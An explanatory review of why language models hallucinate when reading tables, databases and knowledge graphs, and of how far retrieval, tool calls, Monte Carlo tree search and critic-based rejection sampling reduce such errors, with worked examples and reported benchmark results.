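# Hallucination in language models' reasoning over structured data, and whether retrieval or tree search reduces it

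## What hallucination over structured data means, and how retrieval and tree search work

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on very large collections of text, and it stores what it learns in its numerical weights. Researchers call this stored information parametric memory, to distinguish it from the prompt, which is the text a user supplies with a question. Such models answer most questions fluently, but some of the answers are false and are worded no differently from the true ones. Hallucination is the usual name for output that is stated as fact but is false or unsupported by the available evidence.

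Structured data is data whose meaning depends on its arrangement, such as tables, databases, maps and knowledge graphs (which record facts as links between named things). A sentence of prose usually states its subject, but a number in a table cell has meaning only in relation to its row and column. A model that copies a real figure from the wrong cell therefore makes a false statement, just as it would if it made the figure up.

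Take an invented table of four companies' revenue, in millions of euros:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 412 | 455 |
| Birch | 388 | 371 |
| Cedar | 1,240 | 1,310 |
| Dogwood | 96 | 118 |

A user pastes the table into a prompt and asks for Birch's revenue in 2024. The answer "€388 million" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts data in the prompt. The user then asks about 2022, which has no column in the table, and the model answers "€401 million". Birch's published accounts show €365 million, so this is an extrinsic hallucination, meaning output that the given data cannot confirm and that is factually false. With only this table, the right response was abstention, which means declining to answer or asking for clarification because the evidence is missing or contradictory.

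*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination slightly differently, as any addition that cannot be verified from the source, even if it happens to be true. Restricting the term to false additions leaves out some cases, but it lets an experimenter who has the real accounts count hallucinations.

### Writing a table as a string

A language model reads a single sequence, so somebody has to flatten the table first. This step, linearisation, turns a table or graph into one string of text. Row by row, the four companies become:

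```
Company | 2023 | 2024 ; Alder | 412 | 455 ; Birch | 388 | 371 ; Cedar | 1240 | 1310 ; Dogwood | 96 | 118
```

The string mostly preserves the row, since 371 is still close to Birch, but it loses the column. In the table, 371 is under the heading 2024. In the string, that heading is six entries earlier, and the only link between them is that each comes third in its group. The unit is missing because "millions of euros" was in the caption, not in a cell. The data types are missing too. A database would declare 2023 a year and 412 a sum of money, but in the string both are just digits. Small choices in the export can also corrupt the data. If commas separated the entries and the thousands commas stayed in 1,240 and 1,310, Cedar's row would have five entries instead of three.

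Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025) survey the research on this conversion in *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*. They report that the choice of format can change scores on common benchmarks by up to 5%, and that leaving out the marks between parts of a table, or changing the order of the input, has lowered scores by up to 20%. Every format has trade-offs. Markdown and CSV (plain files of comma-separated values) are short, but according to *LTEM* (2026), which proposes an extended Markdown, they cannot faithfully express merged cells or headings on several levels, such as a single "Revenue" heading that spans both years. HTML and LaTeX can, but they use many more tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. JSON, a notation common in programming, can repeat the column name beside every value, so that Birch's row reads "company: Birch, 2023: 388, 2024: 371". *TABQAWORLD* (2026) links that repetition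 to slightly better answers than Markdown or LaTeX gives.

In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested how the order in which a table is written out affects models' accuracy on lookups. They generated tables of 256 cells in five shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. They wrote out each table twice, once row by row and once column by column with every heading beside its values. Three small models answered 300 questions per shape in each format. Each question required finding the row with a known value in one column and returning its value in another. On the tallest tables, accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row-by-row text. On the widest, it was 35 to 59 points higher with the column-by-column text. The cells, question and right answer were the same within each pair, so only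 the way the table was written out can account for the difference.

At least 95% of responses contained a value from the table, so the models rarely made numbers up. When one model, Qwen Coder 3B, read the widest tables row by row, its answer came from the correct row 69.0% of the time but from the correct column only 4.0%. On the tallest tables, written column by column, its answer came from the correct column 77.0% of the time and the correct row 7.0%. These are intrinsic hallucinations of the Birch kind, in which a true number is attached to the wrong label. Heading position also affected accuracy. In a separate run over 16 table shapes, accuracy on column-by-column text was 6.0% with all the headings at the top and 36.4% with each heading next to its column.

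Ma and colleagues interpret this as a general rule that a model recovers a relation more reliably when the text keeps the relation's parts together. They found the same tendency in lists of labelled records as well as in tables. One model had to find the value that two groups of records shared. With sixteen records per group, its accuracy fell from 33% when each group was in one block to 11% when the groups were fully interleaved. They do not identify a mechanism, though other researchers have looked for one inside the network.

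Their models had only three to four billion parameters (adjustable weights), and larger models may be less sensitive to format. On tables from telecommunications standards, *TeleTables* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 85.6% accuracy with HTML and 83.6% with both JSON and Markdown. But that benchmark uses different questions, so model size may not be the whole explanation.

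### Why models guess

Linearisation helps to explain false answers about data in the prompt, but not why a model without the 2022 figure produces one anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation in five steps, drawn mostly from learning theory.

1. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit the model to a large body of text, so that the probability it assigns to a statement comes close to the frequency of such statements in that text. Kalai and colleagues assume that the text contains no errors at all. Real text does, which should only make matters worse.
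2. Such a model can double as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid ones: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test for this classifier consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of random errors.
3. Where the classifier makes mistakes, the model generates errors, at a rate of roughly twice the classifier's or more.
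4. Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, but birthdays do not. If a date is absent from the training text, nothing distinguishes it from the 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting with arbitrary facts of this sort, the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.
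5. Later training is meant to remove such errors, but developers judge their models by benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can gain a point and cannot lose one. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way.

The third step carries most of the weight. The bound behind it is:

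error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of erroneous ones, and the classifier's threshold is a probability of 1/|E|. The factor of two arises because each false statement has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, while the model generates any false statement above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Such a statement therefore counts at least twice as much among the model's errors as among the classifier's. The classifier can also fail by rejecting true statements, which happens when the model gives them too little probability. δ measures how far the total probability that the model places above the threshold differs from the total in the training text. If δ is small, the model also places about as much probability below the threshold as the text does. True statements below the threshold can take up at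 most 1/|E| each, so most of that probability must fall on errors. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the fit, training would already have scaled them.

Like a birthday, a company's revenue can't be worked out exactly from other facts about it. Nothing about Birch implies that it took in €365 million in 2022 rather than €401 million, although its revenue in neighbouring years makes some wrong figures more plausible than others. A small firm's accounts may also appear only once in the training text, or not at all.

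The bound applies to pretrained models and does not make hallucination inevitable in general. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Rarity also does not explain every hallucination. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though books and articles tend to appear many times in training text. They suspect that neural networks are poorly suited to storing such records.

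Letter counting is their simplest example of a poor fit between model and task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The prompt contains every letter, but the model receives the word in fragments such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. A linearised table poses a similar difficulty because it contains all the information, but in a form that makes a particular question hard to answer.

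### Retrieval and tools

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) aims to supply missing facts by fetching passages or records relevant to a question and putting them in the prompt before the model answers. According to *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025), researchers first valued RAG for filling gaps left by training, and later also for updating a system's knowledge and tracing its answers to a source.

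Suppose a folder holds ten years of annual reports from all four companies. A program first indexes the reports by cutting them into passages and computing an embedding for each one, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a user asks for Birch's revenue in 2022, the program computes an embedding for the question too. It then fetches the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and pastes them into the prompt beside the question. The model writes its answer from the combined text.

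Any of these steps can fail. The indexing program may split a table and separate the lower rows from their headings. Because annual reports use similar wording, the nearest passages may be about Birch in 2021, or about Alder. Even when the right table reaches the prompt, the model still has to read it in linearised form. Retrieval can therefore prevent the extrinsic hallucination about 2022 but still allow an intrinsic one. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that search may not prevent miscalculations. They add that when a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

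Tool grounding removes the reading. The model calls a database, map service or program that looks up or computes the answer exactly. For Birch it might write:

```
SELECT revenue FROM accounts WHERE company = 'Birch' AND year = 2022;
```

The database software returns the matching entry whatever the table's size, because it works on the table itself rather than on a text copy of it. Ma and colleagues recommend querying the database over pasting in text for exact lookups whenever possible. The query can still be wrong. The model may query the wrong year, or overlook that a column is in thousands rather than millions, and get an exact value that doesn't answer the original question. If the record does not exist, the database returns nothing, and the model may still make up a number.

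Researchers do not always distinguish retrieval from tools. Li and colleagues count search engines as tools, along with calculators, and many systems retrieve passages and run code in the same session. When such a system outperforms a model that has neither, researchers can't attribute the improvement to retrieval until they have tested retrieval without the code.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search changes how a model works through a problem, while retrieval and tools change what it has to work with. A model that writes out its reasoning normally produces a single chain of steps, and an early mistake tends to carry through to the end. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that explore several possible next steps, score them, and return to earlier points when a path looks unpromising. Depending on the method, each point in the tree is either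 a partial chain of reasoning, which a branch extends by one step, or a complete answer, which a branch revises.

The scores come from a judge, which may be a second language model, the same model assessing its own work, a program that runs code or checks a sum, or a simulator. Papers also call the judge a discriminator, a critic or a reward.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) began in game-playing programs. It selects which branch to explore next using each branch's average score and number of visits. Suppose the question is which of the four companies grew fastest from 2023 to 2024. Branch A starts by subtracting the 2023 figures from the 2024 figures and takes the largest difference, which leads to Cedar with €70 million. Branch B divides each difference by the 2023 figure before taking the largest, which leads to Dogwood, with growth of about 23% against Cedar's 6%. Branch B is right under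 the usual meaning of "fastest".

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the four steps as adapted to language models. In selection, the search starts from the question and follows the most promising branches until it reaches the edge of the tree. In expansion, the model writes one or more new steps from that point. In simulation, it continues the reasoning to an answer, and the judge scores the result. In backpropagation, the search adds the score to the record of every branch along the path. The cycle then repeats. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 simulations per problem as typical, so the method takes much more computation than generating a single answer.

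Selection needs a rule for "most promising". The classic one is UCT (upper confidence bound for trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced. It gives each branch a value:

UCT = average reward + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

N(s) is the number of visits so far to decision point s, N(s,a) is the number of those visits that took branch a, and C is a constant. The average reward favours branches that have scored well. The second term is large for branches with few visits and shrinks as visits accumulate, so C sets how much the search explores. *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) gives √2, about 1.41, as the default value of C.

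Suppose C is 1.4 and the search has made ten visits in all. The judge's plausibility scores average 0.6 over seven visits to A and 0.5 over three visits to B.

- A: 0.6 + 1.4 × √(ln 10 / 7) ≈ 0.6 + 0.80 = 1.40
- B: 0.5 + 1.4 × √(ln 10 / 3) ≈ 0.5 + 1.23 = 1.73

The search tries B next, although A has the higher average. A rule based only on averages would have stayed with A, and with Cedar. But if the judge scored B at 0.1 on each of its next two visits, B's average would fall to 0.34 and the search would go back to A, by 1.43 to 1.33.

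Some systems use a variant called PUCT, which multiplies the exploration term by P(s,a), the probability the language model assigns to step a. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the resulting term as c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). With the same visits and constant as before, and model probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, A scores about 1.04 and B 0.72, so the search stays with the wrong method. When the model's first preference is wrong, as it is here, this weighting prolongs the error, though it saves effort when that preference is right.

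Neither formula includes data from the revenue table. The facts enter only through the judge's scores, so the judge's accuracy limits how well a search can work, and experiments are needed to find out how accurate the judge has to be. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where a program can verify the final answer, as in mathematics and coding. In those areas, they cite routine gains of 10–40% over a single pass that always picks the most likely next word. They describe the scoring as fragile when questions depend on outside knowledge and the judge is noisy.

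### Accuracy and hallucination rate

Most studies of these remedies report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. This differs from the hallucination rate, because a model that abstains more often can be less accurate and still hallucinate less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper of the same name, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got about a quarter right and gpt-5-thinking-mini nearly half.

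A remedy can make a model look worse for the same reason. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 71% to 61%, but its scores imply that its wrong answers also fell, from about 28% to about 9%. A benchmark can reward that improvement by subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer (nine points when t is 0.9) and giving zero for "I don't know". A model then benefits from answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

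An accuracy figure also combines errors with different causes. Li and colleagues separate knowledge-based hallucinations, where facts are missing or misused, from logic-based ones, where the inference is faulty. A model that reads both of Birch's figures correctly but reports a fall of €27 million instead of €17 million has made a subtraction error. Its answer is false and stated as fact, but the model has not fabricated a record, and retrieving more documents would not help. If a model instead invents a figure for 2022, retrieving documents might well solve the problem. An accuracy score counts each of these errors as one wrong answer, and it counts an honest "I don't know" the same way.

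Papers on hallucination rarely separate these. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, as opposed to any wrong or uncertain response. Kim and colleagues propose a simple check, rephrasing the question about ten times without adding information. If the model answers some version correctly, it had the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. About 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never tried a different wording. So when accuracy rises after someone adds retrieval or tree search, the model may be fabricating less, but it may also be reasoning more carefully or guessing more often. Distinguishing these explanations requires counting abstentions separately from wrong answers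 and sorting the wrong answers by cause.

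## Graphs and tables in the prompt: wrong answers from correct data

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, studied how a model misreads correct data by putting the data straight into the prompt, with no search step. They used 5,000 questions from MetaQA, a public set of film questions with its own knowledge graph. The graph stores each fact as a triple, meaning two things and the link between them, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". Every prompt contained the triples that lead from the film or person in the question to the correct answer, plus neighbouring facts, up to about 20 in all. The model, Llama-2-7B, only had to reply with the answer.

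These were one-hop questions, which a single link in the graph can answer. Llama-2 only had to find the right line in a short list and copy the end of it, but it still hallucinated in 5% to 22% of its responses, depending on the network's internal activity.

### Attention and alignment

Llama-2, like nearly all large language models, is a transformer, a stack of layers that each have two main parts. Attention heads give every earlier token a weight, which sets how much that token contributes to the one the model is producing, and each head's weights add up to one. A feed-forward network then transforms the result. Researchers think these feed-forward networks hold much of a model's parametric memory.

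Li and colleagues devised a measure for each part. Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR) is the attention on the shortest path from question to answer, minus the attention on everything else:

SSR = 1/(L · H · |A|) × Σ (α_path − α_rest)

The sum runs over all L layers, all H heads in each layer and all |A| tokens of the answer. α_path is the total attention weight on tokens in the shortest-path triples, and α_rest is the weight on the remaining tokens. If 85% of the attention falls on the path and 15% elsewhere, SSR is 0.70. Li and colleagues expected hallucinations to have a high SSR because they thought the model jumps to a plausible answer without checking it against the surrounding facts.

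Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures how close the model's internal state stays to the supplied facts:

SAS = (1/T) × Σ_t max_i cos(h_t, g_i)

Here h_t is the list of numbers that represents answer token t near the top of the network, and g_i is a similar list for supplied fact i. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The formula takes the cosine between each answer token and its closest fact, then averages over all T tokens. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the model relied less on the supplied facts and more on parametric memory.

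They split the responses at the median of each measure, which gave four groups. They also ran the analysis on two-hop questions, whose answers lie two links away, and on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables from a benchmark called WikiTableQuestions. For the tables they rewrote each cell as a triple of row, column and value. The hallucination rates were:

| Attention | Alignment | One-hop graph | Two-hop graph | Tables |
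|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (low SSR) | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Narrow (high SSR) | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Narrow (high SSR) | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
| Broad (low SSR) | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

The hallucination rate was lowest each time in the group with broad attention and high alignment, and highest in a group with low alignment. Li and colleagues conclude that alignment is the more consistent sign of hallucination and that the role of attention depends on the task.

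The two-hop column doesn't fit that conclusion well. Responses with narrow attention and high alignment were wrong twice as often as those with broad attention and low alignment, so attention separated good answers from bad ones better than alignment did. On tables, the model failed more than 80% of the time regardless of attention or alignment, and the best and worst groups differed by less than seven percentage points.

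The labels "broad" and "narrow" also exaggerate the contrast in the one-hop test. SSR averaged about 0.70 in the broad groups and 0.75 in the narrow ones. If the weights on the path and on the rest sum to one, as the formula assumes, about 85% of the attention fell on the path in the broad groups and 88% in the narrow ones. In a one-hop question, the path is the fact the model needs, so "shortcut" is an odd name for it. When alignment was low, narrow attention was associated with half as many hallucinations as broad attention.

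Across all 5,000 responses, the correlations with the hallucination label were small, at −0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS. The signs make sense if the label is 1 for a truthful answer. Squaring the correlations shows that SSR accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the labels and SAS for about 2%. Both differences are statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a slight difference can be.

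The labels are rough. Li and colleagues counted a response as truthful if it matched the correct answer exactly or scored at least 0.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap. If the correct answer were "John Ford", the false answer "John Huston" would share one of two words, score 0.5 and count as truthful. "I don't know" would score zero and count as a hallucination.

These problems may matter more than the age of Llama-2, which dates from 2023. Hallucinated answers also had higher SSR and lower SAS in two models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The same was true on questions that needed three or four links. Shuffling the other facts in the prompt left SSR largely unchanged.

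### Whether attention causes the errors

These findings do not show that narrow attention or low alignment causes false answers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. A hard question might produce both the odd internal state and the wrong answer. SAS also cannot show that the feed-forward networks are at fault, because the internal state it uses combines their output with that of the attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of such research, argues that researchers have to alter attention and see what changes, not just observe it.

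Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, set five models' attention on the table to zero in a quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking attention in either of the first two quarters cut accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points. In the Llama models, blocking it in the last quarter had little effect, which suggests that earlier layers had already extracted the relevant information from the table.

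They also examined how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose middle layers concentrate their attention on a few cells, answered 200 lookup questions. When the correct cell was among those with the most attention, the final answer was right 66% of the time for Llama and 71% for Qwen. The middle layers had missed the correct cell in 53% of Llama's wrong answers and 74% of Qwen's. Narrow attention may therefore be harmless, or even useful, if it lands on the right cell. SSR cannot show this because it averages over every layer. Blocking out a whole table shows that the models need to read it, but is too crude to show that misplaced attention produces a particular false answer.

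### Using the measures to detect hallucinations

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on SSR and SAS to flag hallucinated answers to one-hop questions. They report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random truthful one, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier reached 0.83 on Llama-2's answers and 0.85 on Qwen2.5-7B's. The best of six existing methods, based on the model's confidence or the meaning of its answers, reached 0.69 for Llama-2 and 0.50 for Qwen. By the study's labels, 56% of the Llama-2 answers that the classifier flagged were hallucinations, and it flagged 52% of all Llama-2 hallucinations. For Qwen, these figures were 40% and 55%.

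As described, though, the detector can't be used on a question whose answer is unknown, because the shortest path runs from the question to the correct answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, claims that its detector needs no labelled answers, but it builds the path in the same way.

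The size of the improvement is also puzzling. Alone, SSR reached an AUC of at most 0.55 and SAS at most 0.63. Two weak signals can be much stronger together, but SSR and SAS both depend on which facts lie on the path, and therefore on the question and its answer, so the classifier may partly have learned which questions are hard.

### Answering from memory with the table in the prompt

Low alignment is weak evidence that a model has reverted to parametric memory, since Li and colleagues did not test what Llama-2 remembered about the films. Changing the table's data so that it contradicts the model's memory is a more direct test.

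Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, made two copies of a football database with the same structure. One contained real facts, and in the other they changed values such as national capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' dates of birth. They put the relevant tables in the prompt, told the model to use only those tables, and asked it 214 matched questions about each copy. If an altered table gave Lyon as the capital of France, the right answer was Lyon.

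GPT-5.4 Mini scored 100% on both the real and the altered data when the answer was in a single row. When it had to combine tables, for instance to get from a player to facts about the player's country, its accuracy was 94.9% with the real data and 84.8% with the altered data. On questions that also required putting events in order, counting or comparing, its accuracy fell from 77.0% with the real data to 58.1% with the altered data. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost only about six points on combined tables and five on the hardest questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 78.5% to 35.4% on combined tables.

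Wang and Liu read the models' explanations and found that many of the changed answers appealed to real-world knowledge instead of the table. This supports the idea that the models fell back on memory, but the evidence is incomplete because Wang and Liu did not test what each model already knew by asking the questions without the tables, or count how many wrong answers matched the real-world value. The groups are also small, and GPT-5.4 Mini's 19-point gap comes from 14 questions out of 74. Still, the pattern casts doubt on scores from tables of real films, countries or athletes, where a model can get the right answer without reading the table properly.

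How often models answer from memory depends on how the prompt presents the conflicting fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier experiments that used prose. In one, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models answered from memory 47% of the time. In the other, a fluent passage supported the false claim, and models followed it 96% of the time. A table cell comes with no supporting argument, so it is probably closer to the swapped name.

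Some researchers have looked for attention heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour memory, hoping to switch off the unwanted ones. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between prompt and memory changes slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to work reliably.

### Misread cells and skipped rows

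Many false answers arise even when the model doesn't draw on memorized facts. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call data referencing errors, in which a model understands a table's format but cites its contents wrongly or leaves some out. An incorrect citation attaches a value to the wrong row or column, or invents a value. An omission drops an entry from a list that should be complete.

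In one example, a model had to find the country with the most silver medals. The table gave the Soviet Union seven gold medals and three silver. The model listed the silver medals of all ten countries and copied nine of the numbers correctly, but for the Soviet Union it wrote seven, the number from the gold column. This was an intrinsic hallucination. The model then compared the numbers it had written correctly and answered "Soviet Union", but the right answer was Sweden, with four.

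To count such errors, Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 compare each response with the table. These are some of the results on WikiTableQuestions:

| Model | Correct answers | Responses with a referencing error | Wrong answers with a referencing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8% | 35.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 16.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 14.0% | 32.6% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 46.0% | 66.6% |
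| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7% | 46.5% | 72.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4% | 5.7% | 16.3% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors, but across families size did not reliably predict error rates. Specialised training did not reduce referencing errors. Extra training on table questions turned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into Table-R1-Zero-7B and raised its accuracy from 43.3% to 76.1%, but its rate of referencing errors went from 17.6% to 19.3%.

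About two thirds of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers contained no referencing error, so they had some other cause, such as faulty arithmetic. Of its responses with a referencing error, 47% still reached the right answer, so an accuracy score would not reveal those errors. This can happen, for example, when the misquoted number is too far from the others to affect a comparison.

The labels are fairly reliable. Three annotators checked 100 of Sonnet's judgments and on average agreed with 92.67% of them. With an error rate of about 7%, the low figure for gpt-oss-20b is less certain than the high ones. Sonnet also needed the correct answer for comparison, and accepted the seven silver medals without it.

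Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything reduced its error rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Rechecking often failed too. Asked to count first places in a table of 20 cycling results, the same model listed 19 rows and answered 16 instead of 17. It went back over the rows several times, once renumbering them, and left out the same row each time. Yang and colleagues suggest that after a first mistake the model relies more on its own text than on the table. In preliminary trials, increasing a model's attention to the table just before it cited a value reduced later errors, but they did not test this at scale.

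### Rejecting responses that misread the table

A fresh attempt often avoids the error, so it is worth having a critic look for misreadings while the model works. Yang and colleagues tried this in two ways. In filtering, the model answers each question eight times and the critic keeps the responses with the fewest referencing errors. In rejection sampling, the critic checks a response in segments, and the model rewrites any segment that fails, up to eight tries.

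Rejection sampling produced the largest gain on a full benchmark, the "up to 12.0%" in the paper's abstract. It raised Distill-Qwen-7B from 54.8% to 66.7% on TableBench, another set of table questions. Filtering raised the same model's average on TableBench from 55.2% to 65.9%. Rejection sampling added less than two points on each of three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, which misread tables less often to begin with.

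These figures are close to an upper limit, because the critic was Sonnet and it was given the correct answer. Yang and colleagues told it to judge only the references to the table, but they gave it the answer because that made it check wrong responses more carefully. A critic that is stricter with wrong responses will tend to select right ones, so some of the gain may come from seeing the answer.

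A critic used in practice has to work without the answer. Yang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter critic on Sonnet's judgments of Qwen3-8B's responses. It scored an F1 of 78.2% at detecting referencing errors, against 69.5% for the same model before training. F1 combines the share of flagged segments that contain an error with the share of all errors that the critic flags. Half of the test segments contained an error, so a critic that flagged everything would have scored 66.7%. The untrained model scored only slightly higher than that, and the trained one, though useful, is far from reliable.

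Rejection sampling with this small critic raised Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on TableBench by 6.9 points instead of 12.0. On WikiTableQuestions, it cut that model's rate of referencing errors from 46.0% to 30.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 14.0% to 10.1%. None of these tests added data to the prompt, so the improvement came entirely from checking and rewriting.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models misread tables too, though the best of them do so much less on simple lookups. *MMTU* (2025), a large benchmark of table tasks, tests whether models can find one cell in a big table. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.92, while GPT-5-Chat, which does not, scored 0.55. DeepSeek's models scored 0.70 with reasoning (R1) and 0.45 without (V3). The equivalent test, finding a fact hidden in long prose, is now too easy to distinguish leading models.

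Wide tables are harder for models than narrow ones. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), GPT-4o answered 52.8% of questions correctly on narrow tables and 27.9% on wide ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also scored lower on wide tables. Misreading may not explain the whole drop, since a system that wrote database queries instead of reading the table also fell, from 76.5% to 57.3%.

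*TableVista* (2026) classified the causes of 100 errors made by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. Misunderstanding the table, such as matching a value to the wrong row or column, accounted for 54%, and faulty reasoning or calculation for 29%. However, the models saw the tables as images, which adds difficulties that text does not have.

The newest evidence comes from *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), which gave AI agents 70 requests from professionals, each with a spreadsheet workbook and the software to search it. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion on an expert's list. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of the time. The tasks were based on work at which AI models had already failed, so the benchmark is harder than ordinary office work. The data was also in a file rather than in the prompt, so an agent could fail by never opening the right sheet.

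Garre and colleagues examined four failures closely, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one, the model was asked for the codes that identify housebound patients in a clinical survey. It gave only three of the eight codes in the file, though with the right values. In the other, it had to decide which of two products had clearance. It said the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification, although another sheet did, and it recommended both products when only one was cleared.

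## Company accounts: looking up, calculating and retrieving figures

Most of the tests so far gave a model one table and a question about it. A company's annual report has many tables, and checking a statement in its text against them often requires a calculation. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models for intrinsic hallucination using annual reports filed in 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They drew ten sentences at random from the section of each report in which managers explain the year's results, hid the figures in them one at a time, and asked a model to restore each one.

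The prompt contained the section's tables (19 on average), the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences before and after the incomplete one. It also included a hint about the kind of value needed, because "revenue rose by ___" could take a percentage or a sum of money. The model wrote out its reasoning and then its answer, which had to match the original in value and unit. Format did not matter, so "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" counted as the same.

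Many figures in a report cannot be worked out from its tables. To exclude them, Zhang and colleagues kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified it as answerable. That left 2,406 figures from 453 companies.

They sorted the figures into four types. Suppose that Birch, the invented company from the first section, reports these accounts in millions of euros:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
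|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 388 | 371 |
| Cost of sales | 236 | 230 |
| Overheads | 98 | 96 |

The four types would then look like this:

| Type | Sentence with a hidden figure | Working | Figures in FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | Revenue was ___ in 2024 | One cell: €371 million | 1,606 |
| Comparison over time | Revenue fell by ___ | (388 − 371) / 388 = 4.4% | 635 |
| Two variables | Gross margin was ___ in 2024 | (371 − 230) / 371 = 38.0% | 135 |
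| Several variables | Operating margin was ___ in 2024 | (371 − 230 − 96) / 371 = 12.1% | 10 |

These counts add up to 2,386, which leaves out 20 figures. A figure's type came from a vote among the models that restored it correctly, so those 20 are probably figures that none of the sixteen models got right.

### Results by model and type

| Model | All figures | Direct lookup | Comparison over time | Two variables | Several variables |
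|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 30.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 81.3% | 84.1% | 80.6% | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9% | 73.5% | 76.1% | 81.5% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 47.5% | 47.8% | 49.9% | 43.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 37.0% | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 10.0% |

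In Claude Sonnet 4's row, the scores by type imply an overall score of about 92%, but the overall score listed is 95.6%. If only one of the type scores is wrong, it must be the one for comparisons, which should then be about 96%.

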